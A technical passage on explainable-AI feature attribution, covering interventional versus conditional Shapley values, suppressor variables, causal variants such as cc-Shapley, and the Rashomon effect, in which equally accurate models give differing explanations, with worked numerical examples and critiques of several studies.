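and for model B the last term is (0.4, −0.4). Both kinds of value add up to the same total, so the correlation part always sums to zero and only moves credit between features. In the mortality model, the whole score for body mass index would be in the correlation part. A split like this would have warned both the fairness reviewer and the auditor, although it inherits the unrealistic inputs of one rule and the estimation problems of the other. Some researchers already compute both, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does when it compares the two rules on four prediction tasks from US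 census data.

The split still does not identify causes in the world. *Null importance* (2026) treats causal relevance as a separate quantity, the largest possible change in the distribution of the outcome from setting the feature to one value instead of another. By that standard, a gene that is correlated with the drug response but does not affect it scores zero, however well it predicts the response.

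*cc-Shapley* (2026) changes the Shapley calculation itself in a similar direction. It explains the outcome instead of a model's prediction, and measures how much a feature says about the outcome when someone has set the other known features by intervention. It replaces *v* with quantities of the form

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]$$

where *Y* is the outcome and $X_j$ is the feature to be scored. If the features in *S* affect neither *Y* nor $X_j$, the *do* term drops out and ordinary data are enough. Otherwise, the calculation generally needs a model of what causes what, and biologists often run a search for genes precisely because they don't have one.

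## A feature that helps the model but says nothing about the outcome

In the gene search, a feature that the model ignored could still deserve credit, because it was correlated with the outcome. Conversely, a good model may rely on a feature that has no correlation with the outcome, because it lets the model remove noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

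*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can make better diagnoses if it corrects for age. Suppose a healthy person's reading is 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A 30-year-old with a reading of 135 then has the disease, while a 70-year-old with the same reading is healthy. The model needs the person's age to tell these cases apart.

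### Subtracting the noise

Haufe and other researchers described a minimal case of this in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this version:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The outcome *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise *n* is independent of *y*. Suppose *n* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than guessing. But the classifier $f = x_1 - x_2$ is always right, because the noise cancels.

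Take a case with *y* = +1 and *n* = −1.5, so the input is (−0.5, −1.5). The classifier that uses only $x_1$ wrongly predicts −1, while *f* returns −0.5 + 1.5 = +1. The two rules for unrevealed features give these values of *v*:

| Known features | Interventional *v* | Conditional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | −0.5 | −0.46 |
| $x_2$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The −0.46 is the average outcome among cases with $x_1 = -0.5$. In those cases the noise was either −1.5 or +0.5, and +0.5 is more likely, so most of them have *y* = −1. Averaging over the two orders gives interventional Shapley values of (−0.5, 1.5) and conditional values of about (0.27, 0.73).

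Both rules give $x_2$ most of the credit. Frye and colleagues showed that conditional values describe the data when the classifier is perfect, as it is here. Learning $x_2$ alone leaves the expected outcome at 0, but learning it after $x_1$ raises the expected outcome from −0.46 to 1. The conditional rule credits $x_2$ for that increase, so a feature can have a high conditional value without being associated with the outcome on its own.

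### Credit without association

Wilming and Haufe, with various colleagues, have proposed a minimum requirement for explanations, which they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature a non-zero score only when that feature is associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature *j*, and the symbol on the right means "is not independent of". The requirement is a one-way implication, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues therefore call it necessary but not sufficient.

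Wilming and colleagues studied a more general version of the example, where the noise in the two features may be only partly correlated, and derived formulas for the scores that common methods give. Most of the methods failed. The table shows the results of applying several of these methods to the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ and the input (−0.5, −1.5).

| Method | What it measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
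| Gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | Average effect of revealing the feature | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | The same, allowing for correlation | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy lost by shuffling the feature across cases | 50 points | 24 points |
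| Marginal plot | Average output among cases with this value | −0.46 | 0 |
| Covariance pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the weights of a linear model, so LIME also assigns importance to $x_2$. Integrated gradients and the standard version of LRP do the same. FIRM, which measures how much the marginal plot varies, gives $x_2$ an importance of zero.

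Wilming and colleagues say the methods that pass do so because they use statistics from the training data. That can't be the whole reason, since conditional Shapley values also use the data and still fail. Unlike conditional Shapley values, the marginal plot and the covariance pattern relate each feature to the output separately, without holding the other feature fixed.

Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. If the second feature were *n*/3, the perfect classifier would be $x_1 - 3x_2$, and the feature with no information about the outcome would have three times the weight of the other.

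The formulas came after a set of simulations. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. A pattern that depended on the class appeared in the top left and bottom left corners. A distractor pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the top left and top right. Since the two overlapped in the top left, a linear classifier could use the top right to subtract the distractor.

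The researchers counted any credit for the right half of the image as an error. They scored each method on how well it ranked the class-related pixels above the others, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. A version of Shapley values that accounts for correlations did moderately well. The covariance pattern, FIRM and two adaptations of the pattern for neural networks scored close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP assigned much more credit to the top right corner, which had only the distractor, than to the bottom left, which had only the signal.

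These scores measure how well each method describes the data. Wilming and colleagues distinguish the features that influence a model from the features related to the outcome, and they treat the second set as the correct answer. If they had chosen the first set, the top right corner would have been a correct answer whenever the classifier gave it weight.

### The covariance pattern

The covariance pattern comes from the 2014 paper. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

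$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x)), \qquad \text{or} \qquad a = \Sigma w \text{ for a linear model}$$

Here *w* contains the model's weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, $x_1$ has a variance of 2, $x_2$ has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1. For the weights (1, −1), the pattern is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The suppressor gets zero because the classifier has removed the noise from its output.

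Other classifiers on the same data get different patterns:

| Classifier | Weights | Covariance pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The pattern accurately describes what the output varies with, not what the classifier uses, so it gives $x_2$ credit when the classifier ignores it and none when the classifier makes full use of it. If a model ignores age, its diagnoses will vary with the age-related part of blood pressure, and it will find the disease too often in older people. The table also shows that the pattern has the statistical association property only if the model removes the noise completely. Otherwise, a feature's covariance with the output can differ from its covariance with the outcome.

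Another limitation is that the pattern is the same for every input. In the simulations, the two neural-network versions produced a map for each image, but the maps closely resembled the average map and looked little like the images they were meant to explain. In the worked example, a reader who is told only that $x_1$ matters and $x_2$ doesn't will be puzzled, because $x_1$ is −0.5 and the classifier predicted +1.

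### The case that faithfulness is not enough

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation of the model function alone can't serve the main purposes people want explanations for, such as checking a model. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants were right to distrust a classifier that relied on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. But a doctor who applied the same rule to the blood-pressure model would reject it for relying on age, which is unrelated to the disease, even though age improves the model's predictions.

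The same difficulty affects checks for discrimination. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using sex as evidence of how well someone will work, or it may be subtracting a difference between men and women in some other measurement so that its output doesn't depend on sex. A regulator can't tell which from the weight alone. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about their watermarks, which a network might use as a clue to the class or treat as a nuisance.

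The second purpose is scientific discovery. In their simulation paper, Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. The best model corrects for sex, and a clinician who sees this may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Repeating the analysis on new patients wouldn't expose the mistake, because the model would need the same correction each time.

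Haufe and colleagues' third purpose is choosing an intervention. A counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which can change the prediction but not the outcome. They also object to faithfulness tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. Removing $x_2$ makes the classifier less accurate, so methods that assign importance to $x_2$ will do well on such a test.

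Their most convincing argument is that one function can use a feature for different purposes on different data. Suppose another dataset has $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = -y + m$, where *m* is separate noise. A low $x_2$ is now evidence that *y* is +1. Someone could use the same classifier, $x_1 - x_2$, on both datasets, and its gradient and interventional Shapley values would be the same for the same input. So no method that uses only the function could show whether $x_2$ is evidence about the outcome or a correction to $x_1$.

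The argument also has a weaker premise, that people who see a high score assume the feature is associated with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues state this as a belief and didn't test it on readers. Haufe and colleagues also accept that some readers want something else. A developer who wants to delete unused features, for example, needs a list of every feature the model uses, including suppressors.

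### Why hiding the suppressor misreports the model

The obvious reply is that the classifier uses $x_2$, so an explanation that gives $x_2$ zero is wrong about the classifier. Janzing and colleagues' causal defence of the interventional rule supports this reply, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, proposes an axiom called sensitivity that leads to the same conclusion. If an input and a reference differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a non-zero score. The classifier returns +1 for (−0.5, −1.5) and −0.5 for (−0.5, 0). Only $x_2$ differs, so the covariance pattern breaks the axiom by giving $x_2$ a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues consider such axioms useful sanity checks, but say they don't establish whether an explanation is correct or fit for a purpose.

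The reply matters in practice when an input is wrong. Suppose a clerk enters a healthy 70-year-old's age as 30. The model compares the patient's reading of 135 with 115, the normal level for a 30-year-old, and wrongly diagnoses the disease. An explanation that left out age because age is unrelated to the disease would hide the cause of the error.

So the model does rely on age, and an explanation of a particular diagnosis should include it. But the reader can't tell from a score of 1.5 or 0.73 why age matters. Someone who has both the weights and the covariance pattern can work this out in a simple case. A weight of −1 shows that the classifier uses $x_2$, and a covariance of 0 shows that its output doesn't vary with $x_2$ across the data. For the doctor, it would be clearer to combine the features and say that the patient's blood pressure is 20 above normal for their age. This faithfully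 describes what the model computes and doesn't suggest that age causes the disease.

### Editing the age and growing older

The two sides also mean different things by changing a feature. Haufe and colleagues say that in their simplest example, an intervention on $x_2$ would not affect the model's output at all. This sounds like a contradiction of the sensitivity calculation, but they are referring to a change in the world, which also changes $x_1$. The blood-pressure model shows the difference:

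| Case | Age entered | Reading | Above normal for age | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the disease | 30 | 135 | 20 | Disease |
| Someone edits the age entry | 70 | 135 | 0 | No disease |
| The person grows older | 70 | 155 | 20 | Disease |

Editing only the age entry changes the prediction. When a patient actually grows older, the reading rises too, and the prediction stays the same. Neither change affects whether the patient has the disease. The interventional score for age describes only the effect of editing the entry.

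A change in the world doesn't always cancel out like this. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from two sensors that pick up the same electrical interference. Shielding the second sensor changes $x_2$ but not $x_1$, so the output changes. Removing the source of the interference changes both readings, but the output stays the same. An analyst therefore has to know whether the suppressor affects the other feature or only shares a cause with it.

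### Methods that try to leave suppressors out

The covariance pattern needs a model with a single set of weights, or at least one whose output has a simple relation to each feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt it to other models with a method called PatternLocal. They first approximate the model near the input with a linear one, for instance with LIME. They then take real cases from the dataset, giving more weight to those close to the input, and measure how each feature varies with the linear model's output. They use this output rather than the true label because using the label would "explain the task, not the model".

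Their own example has two hidden signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a source of noise, *d*. The label is positive if the signals have the same sign. The model sees $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and computes

$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the same score as $x_1$. The covariances of $x_3$ with the three features are in the ratio 1 : −1 : 1, so its covariance with the linear output is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and PatternLocal's scores are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

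This cancellation depends on correlations across the whole dataset and weakens as the method becomes more local. Within a very small neighbourhood, the cases are spread about evenly in every direction, so the features are nearly uncorrelated and the method returns roughly the original weights. If *d* has a variance of 1 and the closeness weighting is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are in the ratio 7 : 11 : 2. A wider neighbourhood removes more of the suppressor's credit but makes the explanation less specific to the input.

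Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of images with block shapes on a noisy background. When neighbouring pixels have correlated noise, the background pixels near a shape become suppressors. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for comparing explanation methods, reports that methods tend to highlight these pixels and do worse as a result. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in most non-linear tasks, but simple edge filters did as well or better in the task where shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise. An edge filter ignores the model, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't prove that a method explains the model.

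PatternLocal did less well on brain scans with artificial lesions. The researchers measured how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so lower scores are better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, LIME 0.171 and integrated gradients 0.101. PatternLocal had the best score only when the researchers limited the comparison to patches with an importance above 0.9. They had also tuned its settings, including the size of the neighbourhood, on images for which they knew the correct answer, which a hospital would not have for real scans.

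*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines a remedy applied to the data, which replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations that have equal variances. Its effect in the two-feature example depends on the version. One version keeps $x_2$ and replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - x_2$, which is *y* itself, so the best classifier gives $x_2$ no weight. Another version treats the two features symmetrically and leads to weights of about 0.89 and −0.45. Its second new feature mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and is associated with the outcome, so analysts can no longer use that feature's score to judge $x_2$ alone.

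### When the causal story decides the score

*cc-Shapley* deals with suppressors by using causal knowledge. Its running example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose:

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

In this simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A patient with a glucose reading of 130 has a 97% chance of diabetes if their carbohydrate intake was 30, but only 0.2% if it was 90, because the large breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

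Causal researchers call this collider bias. Two independent causes become associated among cases with the same value of their common effect. The cc-Shapley calculation avoids it by treating glucose as if someone had set it to 130 directly. A glucose level set this way carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets zero. The paper proves that any feature gets zero if it has no causal connection to the outcome except through common effects.

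The bias can also reverse the sign of a relevant feature's score. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but its conditional Shapley values were mostly negative because the model also included two blood-sugar measurements that both body mass index and diabetes affect. The cc-Shapley values were positive. On real protein measurements, cc-Shapley values were also closer than conditional Shapley values to the scores from considering each protein alone. Nobody knows the correct scores for the real data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the simulations.

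In the noise example, if $x_2$ affects $x_1$, the cc-Shapley values are (0.27, 0). The score for $x_1$ is the same as its conditional score, but the score for $x_2$ drops from 0.73 to 0. The scores no longer add up to the prediction of +1, so they can't serve as a breakdown of it. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each feature needs two fitted models for every possible set of other features. With eight features, each has 128 such sets.

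The larger difficulty is that data alone can't always identify a suppressor. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on only when their positions match. If we write the switch positions and the lamp's state as +1 or −1, then $y = x_1 x_2$. Neither switch on its own is associated with the lamp's state, so under a strict reading of the statistical association property, neither would get credit. When the lamp is on, cc-Shapley gives each switch 0.5, because both affect the lamp.

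Now suppose *y* is one bit of a secret message, $x_2$ is a random key and $x_1 = y x_2$ is the encrypted bit. The relation $y = x_1 x_2$ still holds, and a table of cases would look the same as the lamp's. But the key doesn't affect the message, so cc-Shapley gives the key zero and the encrypted bit 0.5. That is a reasonable answer for someone asking what is connected to the message, but a program that decrypts the message needs the key as much as the encrypted bit.

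## Equally accurate models with different explanations

The lamp and the secret message produce identical tables of cases, so nobody can tell which one a table describes. Choosing a prediction model involves a similar difficulty, because several models can fit the same data about equally well but use the features differently. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after an Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same crime.

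Breiman was comparing two cultures in statistics. One assumes that a particular kind of process generated the data and fits a model of that process. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for accurate predictions. The Rashomon effect is a problem for the first culture because a statistician with many equally good models can't determine which one generated the data, as Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

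Researchers call the collection of good models a Rashomon set. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define it as

$$R=\{f\in F:\; L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

Here *F* is the kind of model under consideration, *L* measures a model's error, $f^*$ is the best model, and *ε* sets how much worse than $f^*$ a model can be and still count as good. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) adds that the set also depends on the dataset and how the researcher measures error.

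For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is their average plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Models A and B from the loan comparison return $x_1$ and $x_2$, respectively, and a new model C returns the average. The last two columns show the factor by which each model's squared error grows when someone replaces one feature's value with its value from a randomly chosen other case. A value of 1 means the error stays the same.

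| Model | Squared error | After replacing $x_1$ | After replacing $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x_1$ | 1.05 | × 2.8 | × 1 |
| B: $x_2$ | 1.05 | × 1 | × 2.8 |
| C: $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1.00 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |

With a margin of 0.05, all three belong to the Rashomon set. A few hundred test cases would suggest that C is better than A, but no number of cases would separate A from B by accuracy, because their errors are exactly equal.

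### Four models of one dataset

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, deliberately built a more elaborate example, which they call a Rashomon quartet. They generated 1,000 cases from the formula

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{3x_1+x_2}{5}\right)+\text{noise}$$

The data also include a third feature, $x_3$, which does not appear in the formula. Each pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, so $x_3$ still helps predict the outcome.

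Biecek and colleagues fitted a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees) and a neural network. On separate test data, all four accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the outcome and had a typical error of 0.354. They then drew partial dependence profiles. To make one for $x_1$, they set $x_1$ to the same value in every case, left the other features unchanged, averaged the model's outputs, and repeated this for other values.

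| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Rises in a straight line | Rises less than a third as steeply | Falls slightly, not significantly |
| Decision tree | Rises, then levels off at the extremes | Not used | Not used |
| Random forest | Rises | Rises, about half as important as $x_1$ | Rises, about as important as $x_2$ |
| Neural network | Rises | Rises, about as important as $x_1$ | Changes direction |

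The differences come partly from how each model learns. The decision tree chooses the feature that helps most at each split. It was limited to three levels of splits and used them all on $x_1$. The random forest restricts which features its trees can use, so they often use $x_3$ in place of $x_1$.

None of the four recovers the formula. The linear model comes closest to the relative weights, but it misses the curve. The tree levels off as the sine curve does, though any shallow tree would, and it leaves out $x_2$. The forest gives a substantial role to a feature that is not in the formula.

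Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal these mistakes because most of each model's error comes from noise. The noise has a standard deviation of one third, so even the true formula would have a typical error of about 0.333. Each model's typical error is 0.354, and since $0.354^2-0.333^2\approx 0.014$, its predictions typically differ from the formula's by only about 0.12.

Biecek and colleagues chose the random seeds and settings to make the models' accuracy match, so the quartet shows that such ties can occur but not how common they are. Their profiles also average over combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur, such as a very high $x_1$ with a very low $x_2$, so some of the disagreement may concern inputs that none of the models will receive. Biecek and colleagues suggest other kinds of profile for examining correlated features.

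More data would not necessarily break a tie. In a simpler example from the same paper, *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the outcome has the same sign as *x* and a size of about $|x|^{0.366}$. The best straight line through zero is $1.27x$, and the best two-level step is −0.73 below zero and +0.73 above it. Both have a mean squared error of 0.041, even with unlimited data. At $x=0.5$, the gradient is 1.27 for the line and 0 for the step. A researcher could break this tie by trying a more flexible model, which would fit the curve better than either.

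### Four models of credit risk

Similar ties in accuracy also occur in real-world data. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a dataset from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, with 23 features of people's credit histories and a record of who defaulted on a loan. They trained several kinds of model and measured how many times larger the error became when they shuffled one feature's values among people.

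| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | × 1.18 | × 1.01 | × 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | × 1.15 | × 1.01 | × 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | × 1.02 | × 1.02 | × 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | × 1.01 | × 1.08 | × 1.00 |

Each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the table gives no good reason to prefer one model over another. Yet an analyst who explained only the logistic regression would report that revolving credit burden matters most of the three, while one who explained the additive model would report that it doesn't matter at all.

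The models may have more in common than the table suggests. An external risk estimate probably summarises much of the credit history in the other columns, so a model that barely uses the estimate could get similar information from those columns. The table shows that the models rely on different columns, but not that they rely on different facts about the borrowers.

Rudin and colleagues also found that a tree with only seven leaves and an additive model with no interactions between features were each about 72% accurate. They attribute the Rashomon effect partly to noise in the outcomes. If two people have identical credit histories but one repays and the other defaults, no model can predict the difference from those histories.

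### The same label from five models

The models in the credit table are about equally accurate but may give the same person different labels. In the single-author preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) asks whether explanations differ even when the labels agree. The study used 24 datasets and five models: a logistic regression, a random forest, and three boosted-tree models built with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. In a boosted-tree model, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

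For each dataset, Thackshanaramana kept the test cases to which all five models gave the same label (68.3% of cases on average) and computed each model's Shapley values for them. In 35.4% of the 93,510 pairwise comparisons between models, the rank correlation between the two models' feature scores was below 0.5, the preprint's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models but 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

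The disagreement often affected the features a reader would notice. In 76.8% of pairs, the two models' top three features differed in at least one place. On census income data, XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age.

The preprint overstates the similarity of such models when it describes them as having "identical predictive behavior". They gave the same labels on selected cases, but on each of the other cases, which made up 31.7% on average, at least one model gave a different label. Models that give the same label can also have different scores, since 51% and 99% both become "yes". If two classifiers returned the same label for every possible input, they would be the same function, and the Shapley values for that label would be identical however the two programs worked. Thackshanaramana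 uses a similar argument to prove that the explanations of tree models converge as data accumulate. So if two models' explanations differ, either the functions or the explanation methods must differ.

Thackshanaramana computed Shapley values with one procedure for the trees and another for the logistic regression, and the preprint's formulas for the two procedures treat correlated features differently. This difference may explain part of the gap between trees and linear models. Using LIME for every model shrank the gap in average correlation from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which is also possible.

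A further experiment was meant to prove that the kind of model causes the disagreement. On identical splits of 20 datasets, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two runs of XGBoost with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 every time. The preprint presents this as its central empirical result, but it doesn't show that the paired runs produced distinct models. Perfect correlation every time suggests that they produced the same function. XGBoost uses the seed for random choices such as which rows or features to sample, so changing the seed has no effect if the settings don't call for sampling. If the paired runs were identical, their agreement isn't evidence that different models of the same kind would agree.

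Models of the same kind agreed much less when they were clearly different from each other. The random forest's average correlation with the boosted trees was about 0.6. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time, not far below the 40% to 49% for pairs of different kinds. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the neural-network result doesn't fully fit the claim that the kind of model causes the disagreement.

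The preprint also contains at least one error. In a worked example, it reports a correlation of 0.30 between two models' scores for the same defendant, but the correlation calculated from the printed scores is about 0.66, which wouldn't count as substantial disagreement. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title makes, that in this setup the explanations of boosted trees were more similar to one another than to those of a logistic regression.

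### Correct about the model, weak evidence about the data

Two equally accurate models that compute different functions should get different model-specific explanations, just as networks trained on different labels should. An auditor examining the census logistic regression needs to know that it relies on sex, even if XGBoost predicts the same label while giving sex little weight. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) makes this a standard for explanations, which should show how competing models differ and should be the same when the models make decisions in the same way.

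These differences can matter when the inputs change. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes a large study in which he and 39 colleagues trained neural networks that usually differed only in their random starting weights. The networks did almost equally well on ordinary test data, but their results varied much more, sometimes ten times as much, on tests of specific weaknesses. For example, image classifiers differed in how well they handled pixelated pictures, and medical-imaging models differed in how sensitive they were to the type of camera. An explanation that was the same for all these networks couldn't help anyone choose between them.

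The same disagreement is a reason to doubt a claim about the data. If an analyst fits model A and reports that $x_1$ predicts the outcome and $x_2$ doesn't, another analyst can fit model B to the same data and report the opposite. Both describe their models correctly, but the claim about the data depends on an arbitrary choice of model. A laboratory that searches for genes faces this problem in practice, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity disagree about which genes matter.

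An analyst could also choose a model dishonestly. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of how much the good models allow this. The measure is 1 minus the largest share of good models that rank the same feature among their top *k*. If the most widely shared feature is in the top three for seven of ten good models, the measure is 0.3. An analyst who wanted to play down even that feature could report one of the other three models without losing accuracy.

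### Explanations reported as findings

Researchers often draw conclusions about the data from a single model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used LIME or SHAP, a popular family of methods for computing Shapley values. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, so it was over half among the rest.

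The reviewers counted a paper even if it claimed only an association between a feature and the outcome, not a cause. This standard is strict, because an explanation of an accurate model can sometimes reveal a real association. Wang and colleagues used simulations to test how often explanations describe the data correctly.

They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlation between two of them, and the number of squared terms and interactions in the true formula. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate of several kinds of model and explained it with SHAP and LIME. They measured direction by changing one feature and checking whether the feature's score moved the same way as the true outcome. They measured strength by comparing how each method ranked the features when applied to the trained model and when applied to the true formula.

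Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But for some datasets, agreement with the true process fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance for LIME's directions. Agreement was higher when the model was more accurate and when the formula had fewer squared terms and interactions. Strong correlation between features lowered agreement the most.

At the strongest correlation setting, which Wang and colleagues used in a third of the datasets, one feature was an exact copy of another, although the true formula could give the two different weights. No model or explanation could recover those weights from the data, so some of the failures show a limit of the data rather than a fault in SHAP or LIME. The criticism of the papers in the review still applies, because real datasets contain near-copies too.

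Models with similar accuracy can have different feature rankings. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the features for each model. In one dataset with 20 features, a feature that ranked first for one model ranked eleventh for another.

Wang and colleagues also found that disagreement between good models' rankings is a useful warning sign. Across the simulated datasets, the more closely the good models' SHAP rankings agreed, the more closely the explained model's ranking matched the truth, with a correlation of 0.79. For LIME the correlation was 0.70. Agreement about the predicted labels was almost useless as a guide, with correlations of 0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME. Agreement between rankings was less informative about direction, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. The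 researchers recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### A range instead of one score

Someone who wants to know about the data can explain the whole Rashomon set instead of one model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any good model, a range it calls model class reliance:

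$$\mathrm{MCR}_-=\min_{f\in R}\mathrm{MR}_j(f),\qquad \mathrm{MCR}_+=\max_{f\in R}\mathrm{MR}_j(f)$$

$\mathrm{MR}_j(f)$ is model *f*'s reliance on feature *j*, such as the factor by which its error grows when someone replaces that feature. If the top of the range of $\mathrm{MR}_j$ across good models is low, none of them relies much on the feature, and if the bottom is high, they all rely on it.

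In the example with models A, B and C, the range for $x_1$ over all linear models within 0.05 of the best is about 1 to 2.8, and at least one good model, B, ignores $x_1$. With a margin of 0.01, the range is about 1.2 to 2.0, and every good model uses $x_1$. The conclusion therefore depends on the margin the analyst chooses.

The range for $x_2$ is the same. None of the good models ignores both features, but a reader could infer from the two ranges that one might. To address this, *Variable Importance Clouds* records each model's reliance on all the features as a single point and examines the resulting cloud. In the example, the cloud would show that models with low reliance on $x_1$ have high reliance on $x_2$.

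Finding every good model is often impractical, but it is possible for some simple kinds of model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a program that lists all the good small trees for a dataset, so an analyst can calculate how much each tree relies on a variable and find the range. For larger sets of good trees, the program draws a sample, which may miss the trees with the highest or lowest reliance.

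A range also doesn't show which values are typical. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) therefore estimates how importance is distributed across the good models, and repeats the calculation on altered versions of the data to see whether the result holds. The distribution is more informative than the range, but it doesn't give the probability that a feature matters in the world. If a class of models contains 90 slightly different formulas that use $x_1$ and 10 that use $x_2$, $x_1$ will look more important only because there are more ways to write formulas that use it.

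These results don't depend on the training algorithm, but they do depend on the kind of model. A range computed over linear models doesn't show which features a good decision tree might use. The usual measure of reliance shuffles one feature at a time, so it too can evaluate models on inputs that never occur.

### What all the good models agree on

Another approach is to report only the statements that hold for every good model. Thackshanaramana cites a 2023 paper by Laberge and colleagues that combines conflicting attributions into partial orders, which rank some pairs of features and leave others unranked. The simplest rule of this kind ranks feature *i* above feature *j* only if

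$$\phi_i(f)>\phi_j(f)\quad\text{for every } f\in R$$

Suppose two good models give an applicant's income, debt and age importance scores of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.2). Both rank age last, so the analyst can report that income and debt each matter more than age, but not which of the two matters more. If a third good model gives scores of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), all three agree only that debt matters more than age. Adding models can shorten the list of agreed statements but never lengthen it, so a long list may just mean that the analyst tried few models.

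Poiret and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of different good models gradually converged as the number of training cases grew. Across five public datasets, the explanations varied greatly with fewer than 128 cases. The 128-case threshold comes from small tables of data and may not apply elsewhere.

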